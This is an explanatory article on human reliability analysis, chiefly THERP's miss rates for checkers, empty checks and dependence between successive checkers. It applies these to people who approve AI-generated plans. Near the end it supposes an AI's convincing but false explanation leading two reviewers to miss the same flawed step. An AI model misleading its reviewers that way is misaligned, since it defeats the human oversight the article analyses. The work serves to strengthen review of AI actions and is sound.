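# Human reliability analysis and the error rates of people who review AI-generated plans

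## What a human error probability is and why plan review needs one

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of engineering methods for identifying the errors people may make in a task and estimating how likely each one is. Engineers and psychologists developed it first for nuclear weapons work and then for nuclear power plants, where they needed probabilities of operator error to use alongside the failure probabilities of pumps and valves. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person makes an error when performing a defined task once. Several HRA methods give HEPs for checking another person's work.

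People now do a kind of checking that the founders of HRA did not have in mind. An AI system drafts a plan, such as a series of changes to a company's database, and a person reads the steps one at a time and approves or rejects each. Anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard needs to know how often a flawed step will pass, and there is reason to think the rate may be high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool push back on whole plans far more often than on single commands, and that most of the paid testers in an experiment let a plainly dangerous command through.

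### Errors over opportunities

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define the human error probability (HEP) as the number of times people made a particular error divided by the number of chances they had to make it. In one study they use, British naval petty officers read power meters aloud from 30 inches away and made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, an HEP of about 0.024. Because the denominator counts occasions rather than hours, Swain and Guttmann gave up the older term "human error rate", which some readers took to mean errors per unit of time.

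What counts as an error depends on the limits the system sets. The scorers in the meter study accepted readings that were one digit off, such as 147 for 148. With no tolerance, the HEP in another study of dial reading was 0.05. Power plant operators seldom need either level of precision, and related work on reading scales found that errors fell more than tenfold when the tolerance doubled. Swain and Guttmann therefore reduced the HEP from 0.024 to 0.0024, then raised it to 0.003 to allow for people who read a meter from farther away.

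That 0.003 is a nominal HEP, the probability listed for a type of task before an analyst adjusts it for conditions. The error rate from the underlying count was eight times higher. Reducing it was a reasonable judgement, but a reader who sees 0.003 in a table can't tell that anyone made one.

Each nominal HEP comes with uncertainty bounds. An entry of 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02) means that the best estimate is 0.01 and that the analysts put the chance of a value outside the range at about 10%. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) states that the bounds rest on subjective judgement. They are not statistical confidence limits.

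### Miss rate, false alarm rate and flaw rate

A person who reviews a plan can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the probability that the reviewer passes a step, given that it is flawed, and the false alarm rate is the probability that the reviewer rejects a step, given that it is sound. The flaw rate describes the plan itself and is the share of steps that contain an error before review.

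Suppose a reviewer goes through 1,000 steps, of which 50 are flawed. The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed steps | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Sound steps | 855 | 95 | 950 |

The flaw rate is 50/1,000, or 0.05. The miss rate is 10/50, or 0.20, and the false alarm rate is 95/950, or 0.10. The probability that any given step is both flawed and approved is the flaw rate times the miss rate:

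0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

If a more careless reviewer, with a miss rate of 0.50, checks a plan from a better AI system with a flaw rate of 0.01, the product is 0.005. This reviewer lets through half as many flawed steps as the reviewer in the earlier example, because the plan has fewer flaws to miss. The risk therefore depends on both the miss rate and the flaw rate, as well as the length of the plan. If each step has a 0.01 chance of carrying a flaw past the reviewer, a 20-step plan has about an 18% chance of at least one undetected flaw, assuming flaws and misses are independent from step to step.

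The table also shows why a rejection rate, the easiest figure to get from software logs, cannot substitute for a miss rate. This reviewer rejected 135 of 1,000 steps. Someone who rejected 13.5% of the steps at random would have the same rejection rate and a miss rate of 0.865.

Miss rate and false alarm rate also tend to move in opposite directions. Swain and Guttmann describe "inspector flinching", in which a safety-minded inspector of pressure vessels rejects acceptable welds that lie close to the limit, while an inspector concerned with production accepts some that fall slightly below it. Neither inspector necessarily sees the welds better. A plan reviewer can likewise lower the miss rate by becoming more suspicious of everything, but will then send back more good steps, so a miss rate means little unless the false alarm rate is reported with it.

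### How the probabilities enter a risk assessment

HEPs are mainly used in probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how likely a complex system is to fail and with what consequences. Boring (2012) explains in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* that the assessment lays out sequences of events in which each node can succeed or fail. Engineers supply the failure probabilities for equipment such as pumps, while those for operators' actions come from HRA. Boring puts nominal HEPs for skilled actions at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

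Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator, divide the analysis into three phases: identify the possible errors, model them as part of the wider system, and quantify them. In Bell and Swain's fuller procedure, the analyst visits the plant, has operators talk through the job, breaks it into steps and lists the likely errors at each step. The analyst then puts those errors into an event tree, a diagram that forks at every step, with success on the left branch and failure on the right.

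One of their examples concerns a small leak of reactor coolant. A senior operator in the control room must tell a second operator to do three jobs on three lower levels of the plant, and the second operator must remember all three from spoken instructions. The senior operator can forget to give the order, and the second operator can forget any of the three jobs. Each of these four omissions has a nominal HEP of 0.01. The error-free path through the tree therefore has a probability of 0.99⁴, or 0.961, which leaves about 0.039 for at least one omission.

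The analyst next adjusts each HEP for performance shaping factors, which are conditions that raise or lower it. Kelly and Boring separate internal factors, such as a person's skills and attitudes, from external ones, such as noise or the layout of controls. For experienced staff working under moderately high stress, Bell and Swain have the analyst double the HEPs for step-by-step tasks and multiply them by five for tasks that require keeping track of several things at once. If the HEP for each of the four omissions doubles to 0.02, the chance of at least one omission rises to about 0.078.

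The arithmetic so far has assumed that errors on different steps are independent. Dependence is the degree to which failure on one task makes failure on a second more likely. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a technician who calibrates two gauges in succession, with an HEP of 0.05 on each alone. If failure on the first raises the HEP on the second to 0.20, the probability of getting both wrong is 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.01. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.0025. Swain and Guttmann say that ignoring dependence is the most common mistake people make in using their tables.

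Finally, recovery is the detection and correction of an error before it does harm. A nominal HEP includes errors even if they are later corrected. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a driver who starts a car three times a day and has an HEP of 0.01 for trying the key upside down. The driver will make this error about once a month and correct it every time. Bell and Swain usually account for recovery only after calculating a first total, because a sequence that hardly matters even without recovery needs no further work. In the coolant example, a check with a four-in-five chance of catching each omission, independently of the others, would reduce the probability from 0.078 to about 0.016.

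Plan review is the recovery stage in this scheme. The flaw in the AI's plan takes the place of the first person's error, the reviewer is the recovery factor, and the miss rate is the HEP of the checking task. THERP, the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, has a table for checking tasks, with values from 0.01 to 0.20 for a single checker. For a nuclear plant, the handbook also gives the probability that the operator made the original error. Its tables describe people, so the flaw rate of AI-generated plans has to come from tests of the AI system.

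### From weapons work to reactors

The method began at Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, where analysts were estimating the effect of human error on a weapon system by the early 1950s. Alan Swain, a psychologist there, presented THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, at a symposium in 1962. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) describes it in five steps: define the system failure, list the human operations, predict an error rate for each, work out the effect on the system, and recommend changes. The analyst repeats the steps until the predicted loss is acceptable. Swain's colleague L. W. Rook had devised the approach for errors in industrial production, and Swain extended it to military operations. According to Boring, Swain's group collected data on human performance during the 1960s mainly to support the reliability of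 weapons assembly.

Human reliability analysis moved to reactors with WASH-1400, the 1975 study of accident risk at American nuclear plants. Swain and Guttmann were the study's human reliability analysts. Its summaries left readers unsure how the two had arrived at particular HEPs, and they wrote the handbook partly to explain their derivations. The draft appeared in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. The final edition, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, followed in 1983.

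Many methods followed THERP. HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (1986), multiplies a probability for a general type of task by factors for the conditions that make error more likely. Swain published a simplified THERP, called ASEP, in 1987. ATHEANA and CREAM, both from the 1990s, give more weight to the context of an error and to the operator's thinking. SPAR-H (2005) returned to a simpler scheme built on THERP. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since developed IDHEAS-G, for which its staff gathered error data through an extensive literature review. A 2009 survey that Boring cites counted 39 distinct methods. In *The Diamond Anniversary of THERP*, Boring calls THERP a "ubiquitous legacy method" and notes that analysts still benchmark newer methods against it.

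### Where the numbers come from

Swain and Guttmann rank their data sources by relevance to a nuclear plant. Records from nuclear plants come first, then training simulators, process industries such as chemical works, comparable industrial and military jobs, field studies of real tasks, and laboratory experiments with artificial tasks. They remark that ranking the sources by how much data is available would almost exactly reverse this order.

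Field counts are the most relevant and the hardest to get. American plants file incident reports, but these include only the errors that got through, not those a colleague caught in time. The error count is therefore incomplete, and often nobody knows how many times staff did the task. A company's log of incidents from approved AI plans would have the same gap, because it would omit approved flaws that happened to do no harm. Simulators avoid much of this problem because the trainer controls the faults and can count the responses, but in 1980 no one had yet run an extensive programme to collect HEPs from them.

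Laboratory studies provide many exact error counts, but under conditions unlike those in the workplace. Swain points out that university experimenters often make a task hard on purpose, because frequent errors let them reach statistical significance with fewer subjects. He judged that error rates in the field are often at least a hundred times lower. For its AIR Data Store, an early bank of human error rates, the American Institutes for Research multiplied laboratory rates by about 0.008 to allow for the difference. A correction that large, applied across many tasks, can easily affect the estimates more than anything the experiments measured.

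Analysts use expert judgement to fill the remaining gaps and to decide how far to adjust everything else. For the handbook, Swain and Guttmann relied on informal opinions from people who knew the tasks well, usually two or three at a time. Before that, weapons analysts had for years assigned an error probability of 0.01 to almost every human action because they had nothing better. Swain called the prediction of human behaviour "an art as well as a science". *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limits.

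Swain and Guttmann thought such numbers were good enough only for comparing arrangements of equipment or procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. Their 1980 draft gives HEPs for misreading a meter, skipping a step and turning the wrong switch, but none for errors of judgement as such, because they had too few recorded cases to work from. Errors of judgement matter most for plan review, since a reviewer may read every word of a flawed step correctly and still misjudge it and approve it.

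## How THERP rates a person who checks another's work

The part of THERP closest to plan review is a short table of HEPs for people who check a colleague's work. Each HEP is a miss rate. Swain and Guttmann published the table in the October 1980 draft of their handbook and revised it for the 1983 final edition. The handbook's tables are still used for teaching. *P-203* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), a training course for the US nuclear regulator, reprints them in an appendix.

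### The entries and their bounds

In the 1980 draft, four kinds of check have a value of their own.

| Kind of check (1980 draft) | HEP | Uncertainty bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Routine, without written materials | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.9 |
| Special, short-term, one of a kind | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Hands-on, with measurements or similar activity | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.5 (as printed) |

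Routine checking with written materials includes looking over a worker's shoulder and going through a completed list or procedure. The nominal probability that the checker misses an error is 0.10, with bounds of 0.05 (a factor of two below) and 0.50 (a factor of five above). Swain and Guttmann evidently thought a checker was more likely to be much worse than the nominal value than much better.

The value doubles to 0.20 when the checker has nothing written to work from. Swain and Guttmann made the bounds pessimistic here because a person without a list can easily overlook an item. Few experiments have tested how much written aids help a checker. *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance* describes the first one that its author, Fosshage, knew of, in which an observer used a simple checklist to verify a basic assembly task as it was being done. A job aid had only a limited effect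 on the observer's performance. This result doesn't support a factor of two, though one simple task can't settle the matter.

A one-of-a-kind check is a break in routine, as when an operator asks a colleague to come and look at something, or a supervisor checks a novice. Swain and Guttmann expected the checker to be more alert in such cases and put the HEP at 0.05. In hands-on checking, the checker uses an instrument or otherwise takes an active part. They judged that the checker then performs nearly as well as the original worker, so they put the HEP at 0.01. The printed upper bound of 0.5 for this entry is probably a misprint for 0.05, which is the upper bound for the chapter's other entries of 0.01 with a lower bound of 0.005.

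For the remaining rows, the analyst uses other chapters for valves and walk-around inspections, and assumes an HEP of 0.5 for a second checker or for one member of a two-person team who reads out the steps and checks the other. Swain and Guttmann gave little or no credit to people who check their own work. The table has no false alarm rates, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how many sound items a checker with a miss rate of 0.10 would reject.

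The 1983 edition states uncertainty as an error factor. The analyst divides the HEP by this number to get the lower bound and multiplies by it to get the upper bound. Bell and Swain, whose worked examples use the 1983 tables, give 0.05 (0.01 to 0.25) for the special check. The nominal value is the same as in 1980, but the upper bound, which is the plausible worst case, rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

Differences between people account for only part of this width. L. W. Rook of Sandia found in six months of defect records from a plant making electronic and electromechanical components that the worst workers produced about twice as many defects as the best. Swain and Guttmann assumed a fourfold spread in HEPs between the 5th and 95th percentiles for nuclear plant staff. The nominal values in the checking table differ twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.20, so on their figures the kind of check matters more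 than who does it. But their fourfold spread is for trained, experienced staff whose managers retrain or reassign poor performers, so a company that lets any employee approve an AI-generated plan can't assume so narrow a spread.

### Where the values came from

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from experiments and studies of inspectors in industry, most of them from the late 1950s and the 1960s, and drew on their own experience of weapons production. The inspectors in those studies found between 30% and 90% of the defects.

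The 0.10 comes from WASH-1400, whose failure data appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975). There, Swain and Guttmann assigned a 10% error probability to monitoring or checking another person's work. When they wrote the handbook, they found no data that warranted changing that figure, but they halved it for special checks and doubled it for routine checks without written materials. The table's only other basis is a comparison between hands-on checkers and the people they check.

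THERP's estimates look favourable to the checker compared with the inspection studies. Inspectors who find 30% to 90% of defects have miss rates of 0.70 to 0.10. THERP's value for routine checking with written materials is 0.10, equal to the best of these rates, and its values for special and hands-on checks are lower still.

Inspectors in the studies detected defects best when they took an active part in production and looked for only one or a few well-defined defects, and worst when they inspected passively and had to watch for several kinds of defect in each unit. Swain and Guttmann reasoned that checking in a nuclear plant is generally less passive than inspection on an assembly line, and that the checker usually knows exactly what to look for.

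But detection was also poor where defects were rare, at 1% of units or fewer. Errors in a nuclear plant are about that rare or rarer. If an operator's HEP for a task is 0.003, a colleague who checks the task a thousand times will have about three errors to find. This rarity raises the miss rate, and the table does not adjust for it. A reviewer of plans from a good AI system has the same problem, and must also watch for many kinds of flaw at once, which the old studies linked to poor detection too.

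There is still little evidence from the nuclear industry on how well checking works. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) reviewed checking practices across high-hazard industries and found that organisations trust two-person and independent checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. They found no evidence on the effectiveness of the checking methods that the nuclear and energy sectors teach their staff. Their consultancy had also helped a British nuclear operator with a safety review, and the operator's records linked a large proportion of human failures to checking. None of this provides a rate to replace 0.10. The better-measured figures come from other fields, such as proofreading, code review and radiology.

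### What the checker must be able to see

Swain and Guttmann assumed throughout the table that the checker can observe the state of the item directly and has nothing to interpret. A valve is open or shut, and a meter shows the required value or it doesn't. The checker may fail to look, or may look and fail to notice the item's state, but a checker who notices it will know that the item is wrong.

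Some flaws in an AI-generated plan meet this condition. Suppose a user asks an AI system to delete the 2022 orders from a database and the plan contains a step that deletes the 2023 orders. The reviewer can find the flaw by comparing two lines of text. Suppose instead that the step removes a column that seems unused but that a billing program reads once a month. Nothing in the step looks wrong, so the reviewer has to know about the billing program, or think to look for something like it, and then work out what will happen when it next runs.

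The table's values can apply at most to flaws like the wrong year. Finding the billing flaw requires judgement, for which the 1980 draft gives no HEPs. Bell and Swain write that information on errors of interpretation and decision-making was still scarce in 1983.

### Why checkers miss visible errors

Even within that condition, a miss rate of 0.10 seems high for something as plain as a switch in the wrong position. Swain and Guttmann attribute this to expectancy. A checker who believes the worker is reliable expects the work to be correct, and this expectation shapes what the checker perceives. As a result, the checker often fails to "see" an error that is in full view and needs no interpretation.

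Bell and Swain's 1983 values show roughly how much they thought expectation affects a checker. In one example, an operator reads indicator lamps to see whether some pumps are running. The handbook treats the chance of misreading a lamp as negligible, and Bell and Swain enter 0.001 only to keep the branch in their event tree. In another, a supervisor sends an operator to check a switch after a colleague has finished a test. They put the probability that the operator fails to recognise a wrong setting at 0.05, because the operator strongly expects the switch to be in the correct position. Both tasks involve looking at a simple indication, yet the second probability is fifty times the first. Both figures are estimates, so the ratio reflects what the analysts believed and is not a measurement of the effect of expectation.

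A checker who has less trust in the worker, such as when the worker is a novice, may take extra care. Swain and Guttmann allowed an analyst to use 0.05 instead of 0.10 in such a case, but only with evidence that the checker does behave this way, because they did not think anyone could predict it in general.

Watson and Sides describe several working arrangements that strengthen a checker's expectations. If the worker tells the checker beforehand what the answer should be and is wrong, the checker expects the wrong answer. Checkers may not challenge staff who outrank them. In the nuclear review, two-person checks had become habitual, and staff rarely appraised the work properly because they relied on someone else to spot errors.

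Reviewing an AI-generated plan is similar. The AI system usually explains why each step is right, so the reviewer reads the expected answer before judging the step. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of sound plans from the same system also has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and because that expectation is usually correct, it is hard to put aside when it is wrong.

### Checks that nobody really carries out

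All the values so far apply to checks that people perform. Swain and Guttmann cover skipped checks under administrative control, their term for the checking that a plant requires and how far its staff do that checking and follow other plant policies.

They illustrate the difference with a case from an assembly plant. The written procedure required an assembler to call an inspector whenever a bolt had to be tightened to a set torque. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in a separate set of procedures, watch the meter on the wrench over the assembler's shoulder, and say whether the reading was right. A check done that way should catch nine in ten wrong settings.

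In practice the assembler called over a friend, Joe, who asked what the torque was supposed to be, and the assembler told him. Joe then looked over the assembler's shoulder while the assembler looked back at him, and neither watched the meter. After a while Joe said "OK, that's it", and the assembler stopped.

Swain and Guttmann counted this as one person working without a check. If the assembler's human error probability is 0.01, an analyst who trusts the written procedure will multiply it by 0.10 and report a joint failure probability of 0.001. The true figure is 0.01, ten times higher. The plant's paperwork would not reveal the mistake, because the inspector had attended and agreed every time.

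The case also bears on the old objection that workers take less care when they know someone will check them. Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that this could make the pair less reliable than the worker alone. With a miss rate of 0.10 for the checker, the worker's HEP would have to rise more than tenfold to cancel the benefit of the check, and they knew of no such case in the kind of work they covered. Their arithmetic holds for a genuine check, but Joe was catching nothing, so any care the assembler gave up by watching him instead of the meter made the pair less reliable.

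An analyst can allow for empty checks by separating two probabilities. Let *c* be the probability that someone carries out the check as intended, and *m* the miss rate when they do. If an empty check catches nothing, the overall miss rate is

(1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*

With *m* at 0.10, a check that people carry out properly 99% of the time has an overall miss rate of about 0.11. The rate rises to 0.28 if they carry it out properly 80% of the time, and to 0.55 at 50%. Once a modest share of checks are not carried out properly, those checks account for more of the misses than proper checks do.

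Bell and Swain use the same separation in an example based on the 1983 tables. After a monthly test of an emergency diesel generator, an operator must leave it set to start automatically. They calculate a probability of 0.009 that the operator leaves it in the wrong state. They then add a checker, and with it three new ways to fail:

- The supervisor may forget to order the check (0.01).
- The second operator may forget to make it (0.001).
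- The second operator may look at the switch and fail to see that it is wrong (0.05).

Together these give the check a failure probability of about 0.06. The chance that the generator stays in the wrong state falls from 0.009 to 0.00054, a seventeenfold improvement. Bell and Swain warn that a checker does not ordinarily help this much. The example relies on a special check that a supervisor orders orally. Using the draft's 0.10 for routine checking instead of 0.05 would make the improvement about ninefold.

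The timing of the check also matters. In a variant of the example, an inspection halfway through the month has the same miss rate of 0.05, but it only cuts the generator's average unavailability from 0.009 to about 0.005, because an error has already kept the generator out of service for two weeks by then. Reviewing an AI's actions after it has carried them out has the same limitation, and some of those actions can't be undone.

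A signature is weak evidence that a check took place. In another of Bell and Swain's examples, an operator tests a pump, signs the form and hands it to the shift supervisor, who looks at the recorded flow rate, sees the operator's signature and signs too. Bell and Swain give the supervisor no credit for catching valves left in the wrong position, because the supervisor's signature confirms only the flow rate and that the operator signed. They note that some plants wrongly treat this second signature as verification of the test.

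The 1980 draft's guidance on maintenance procedures makes a similar point about valves, breakers and switches. Up to three-quarters of undetected alignment errors arise when staff return equipment to service, and a second person is less likely to check positions at that stage. Under the guidance, someone other than the worker should therefore look at the equipment itself, since log entries and tags may be wrong. An AI's own summary of a step in its plan is like a log entry, and a reviewer who reads only the summary hasn't checked the command.

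### How often people follow the rules for checking

The 1980 draft has a separate table giving the probabilities that staff will fail to follow plant rules. Some of these are far higher than the probabilities for ordinary slips.

| Rule that a person may fail to follow (1980 draft) | HEP | Uncertainty bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start a required check | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Carry out a plant policy when nobody checks | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
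| Use control room procedures in normal operation | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Use written calibration procedures | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Use written maintenance procedures | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.9 |
| Use a checklist properly | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Swain and Guttmann wrote that they had no basis for an estimate for control room procedures under abnormal conditions. They based their other estimates on visits to several plants and believed they were conservative, but some reviewers of the draft thought the estimate of 0.5 for checklists was too optimistic.

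Using a checklist properly means performing each step and ticking it off before starting the next. At several plants, Swain and Guttmann saw people perform several steps and then tick them all off together. The 1983 edition keeps 0.5 and widens the bounds slightly, to 0.1 and 1.0. Bell and Swain tell analysts to use 0.5 when they know nothing more about a plant, and to choose a lower figure if they have seen that its administrative control is excellent or a higher one if they have seen that it is very poor.

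How a person ticks off a list affects the chance of missing something on it. In the 1983 tables, the probability of omitting a step from a long procedure is 0.003 if the worker ticks properly, 0.01 if the worker doesn't, and 0.05 if the worker doesn't use the procedure at all. For a person checking items against a list, the handbook gives 0.01 for someone who ticks each item on seeing it and 0.1 for someone who looks at several and then ticks them together. If half of checkers work each way, the average is 0.055, and the hasty half account for about nine-tenths of the misses.

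Review software can force a person to click once for every step of a plan, in order, but a reviewer can still skim ten steps and then click ten times. Swain and Guttmann's values depend on the checker looking at each item while ticking it, and the click record does not show whether the reviewer did this.

A good tagging system can also fail when people are busy. One plant had a dedicated controller who issued and logged numbered tags for equipment under maintenance. After a job, the controller went to each item, removed that job's tags and, if no other tags were left on the item, restored it to its normal position. Swain and Guttmann considered this an excellent system. When short of time, though, the controller would remove the tags from some valves without restoring them and ask another operator to finish the job from a list. Until that operator reached them, those valves were in the wrong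 position with no tags to show it. For a plant that doesn't tag such equipment at all, the 1980 draft has the analyst multiply the relevant HEPs by ten, up to a maximum of 0.5.

Bell and Swain consider it one of the most serious mistakes in a human reliability analysis to assume, without investigating, that staff always follow plant policy. Swain and Guttmann intended the handbook partly to help plants find and improve policies and written procedures that make errors more likely. Stricter rules alone may not help. At one plant, management required technicians to follow procedures step by step and could dock their pay if they didn't. The highly skilled technicians still only glanced at the procedures, which were often open to a page that didn't list the work they were doing. The problem eased only after the plant rewrote the procedures to remove excess wording.

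## Why a second checker adds less than expected

Two checkers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, meaning that the second checker is no more likely than usual to miss an error the first has missed. Swain and Guttmann considered such independence between two people "most unusual". Their method, THERP, therefore gives the second checker a higher miss rate for errors the first has missed.

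### The five levels of dependence

Dependence can take any value from none to complete, but Swain and Guttmann reduced it to five levels so that analysts could choose one. Each equation below gives the probability of failing the second task given failure on the first, where *N* is the HEP of the second task on its own. The last two columns apply the equations to two checkers who each have a miss rate of 0.10.

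| Level of dependence | Probability of second failure, given the first | Second checker's miss rate | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The three middle equations raise the probability from *N* toward 1 by a twentieth of the distance at the low level, a seventh at the moderate level and half at the high level. Suppose workers make 1,000 errors and the first checker misses 100 of them. An independent second checker would miss 10 of those 100, but under high dependence the second checker would miss 55.

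The handbook has no fixed rules for choosing a level. Dependence is higher when two tasks are close together in time and space, and when two people have similar status, training and responsibilities. An analyst who can't decide between two levels should use the higher one.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with someone checking their own tax return. If the person immediately adds up a column again in the same order, the check has high dependence on the original sum. Adding from the bottom up reduces the dependence to low, though a carelessly written 3 may still look like an 8. If the person waits a day and starts afresh, the new arithmetic is practically independent of the old. Waiting helps much less with errors of interpretation, because someone who misunderstands an ambiguous instruction one day will probably misunderstand it the same way the next. For those errors,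 Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high or complete dependence.

Complete dependence can also arise between two parties. A firm that prepares a tax return from a customer's records can't catch an expense that is wrong but believable, because it has no other source to check it against. People who review a plan using only the AI system's description of a database have much the same problem, no matter how many of them there are.

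### Repeated inspections

In THERP, a second checker on a routine task has a 0.5 probability of missing an error that the first checker missed, which reflects high dependence between successive checkers. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, the pair miss 5%, five times as many as two independent checkers with the same miss rate would. Analysts should give no credit for a third checker. Swain and Guttmann reasoned that later checkers don't expect to find anything wrong and may regard the job as "make-work".

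They knew of no studies of repeated checking in nuclear plants. The closest evidence was an experiment at an electronics assembly plant that Harris and Chaney described in 1969. Experienced inspectors found 45% of the defects in the first inspection and about another 15% in each of the next two. They found far fewer in later inspections and essentially none after the sixth.

Three inspections together found about 75% of the defects. They would have found 83% if each had caught 45% of the remaining defects, as the first did. The shortfall is clearest in the second inspection. Of every 100 defects, the first inspection missed 55 and the second missed 40 of those, so the miss rate rose from 0.55 to 0.73. The new rate is 39% of the way from 0.55 (no dependence between inspections) to 1 (complete dependence), which lies between THERP's moderate and high levels of dependence.

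Swain and Guttmann expected plant checkers to do worse than the inspectors in the experiment, who knew they were in one and saw it as a challenge. A second checker on a routine job has little motivation to search carefully. Assuming high dependence gives a somewhat more pessimistic estimate than the experimental result, as their argument implies it should.

SPAR-H, the simpler method built on THERP, gives a second checker more credit. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) explains that the method's rule sets a minimum of moderate dependence for a second checker and high dependence for a third or fourth. Moderate dependence raises a checker's miss rate from 0.10 to 0.23, less than half of THERP's 0.5. Whaley and Kelly restrict the rule to checkers who stand at the operator's shoulder. They consider dependence likely if the two people know and trust each other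 and the second check doesn't use a form.

### The basis of the equations

The fractions in the three middle equations did not come from measurements. Yang and Park (2026) object in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the fractions have no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

In the 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann chose their dependence fractions by judging which results seemed believable. They rejected a scale divided into quarters because, for two tasks with HEPs of 0.01, moving from zero to low dependence would have made a double failure about 25 times as likely, which they thought was much too large a jump. They also rejected a logarithmic scale because it made double failures look unrealistically rare. The fractions they chose gave results in between.

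Swain and Guttmann called the values interim and told analysts to use real data on dependence wherever it existed. They doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem. These caveats are a reasonable defence of a first attempt in 1980, but they don't justify using the same values in 2026.

Yang and Park propose replacing the five equations with one. If *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, the probability of the second failure is

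*a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*

and the analyst estimates *a* from data. They tried this with student operators who were starting up a simulated reactor. For each pair of actions, they counted the students who failed the first and worked out what share of them also failed the second. Across eight pairs, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, too wide a range for any single level to fit.

These percentages come from very small counts. Only 12 to 16 students attempted each pair of actions, and one of the two values of 100% comes from a single student who failed both. All eight pairs had at least one student who failed both actions. A pair with none would have scored zero, so the selection of pairs may exaggerate dependence. Each student performed both actions alone, so the results can't show how one checker affects another.

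Yang and Park then found that dependence was higher when both actions used the same area of the display. It was also higher when the actions involved different kinds of thinking, perhaps because a diagnosis and the response to it form one continuous task. Their model explained only about a third of the variation in dependence, and they describe the analysis as preliminary.

### When one failure makes the next less likely

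THERP leaves out negative dependence, in which failure on one task makes failure on the next less likely. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, describe an operator who fails to start Pump A and is then more likely to start Pump B successfully. Swain and Guttmann knew that people often take extra care after a mistake, and that rivalry between workers can produce negative dependence. They ignored such cases because they thought they were rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant.

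Herberger and Boring also argue that the equations can conflict with the laws of probability when two tasks have different HEPs. Take two checkers with miss rates of 0.10 and 0.01 under high dependence. If the better checker goes second, the equations give a joint miss rate of 0.10 × 0.505, or about 5% of errors. If the better checker goes first, they give 0.01 × 0.55, or about 0.6%. The 5% figure is impossible if the better checker misses only 1% of errors overall. The conflict disappears when the two miss rates are equal, as they are in the table above.

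A set of alternatives to THERP's equations covers the whole range from the smallest possible overlap between two failures to the largest. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, the high positive level gives a 0.55 probability that the second checker misses an error the first missed, the same as THERP. The high negative level gives 0.05, so only 0.5% of errors get past both checkers.

Plan reviewers with different strengths could achieve negative dependence. In an appendix to the handbook, the Sandia statistician R. G. Easterling suggests calculating the chance of a double failure separately for each set of conditions and averaging the results. The same method works for different kinds of flaw. Suppose half the flaws in a plan concern dates and half concern permissions, and two reviewers work separately. If each misses 2% of the date flaws and 18% of the permission flaws, each misses 10%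 overall, and together they miss 1.64% of all flaws. If one of them instead misses 18% of the date flaws and 2% of the permission flaws, together they miss only 0.36%.

These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Even if two reviewers have never met, their errors can still be dependent because the same flaws are hard for both to spot.

### Two reviewers who read the same explanation

Whaley and Kelly trace dependence between major errors to a mindset that persists from one task to the next. An operator who misunderstands the situation is likely to make further errors until new information corrects the misunderstanding, whereas a slip of the hand by an operator who understands the situation does not make the next action more likely to fail. Bringing in a different crew or waiting a long time may not remove the dependence, because a whole organisation can share the same mistaken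 belief.

In one example, a reactor was losing coolant during a shutdown, and Whaley and Kelly consider what would happen if the operators disbelieved the instruments that showed the level falling. Once the level fell far enough, pumps would start to malfunction and alarms would sound. Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence to the operators' next task because the alarms would force the operators to reassess. Under the NRC's guidance for IDHEAS, analysts similarly work out how the first failure changes the context of the second, then recalculate the probability of the second failure.

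An AI system's explanation of its plan could give two reviewers the same mistaken belief. Suppose the explanation includes a convincing but false claim that no program uses a certain database column. Both reviewers then start with that belief and will tend to miss the same errors, even if they never discuss the plan. This is an inference from research on reactor crews, and experiments with AI users only partly support it.

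*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) identifies questions that most people answered correctly on their own but that people got wrong after seeing an AI system's suggestions. Suggestions failed to help when checking them took more effort than answering unaided, or when they introduced a distracting option. On questions like these, a second reviewer who sees the same suggestion is likely to repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

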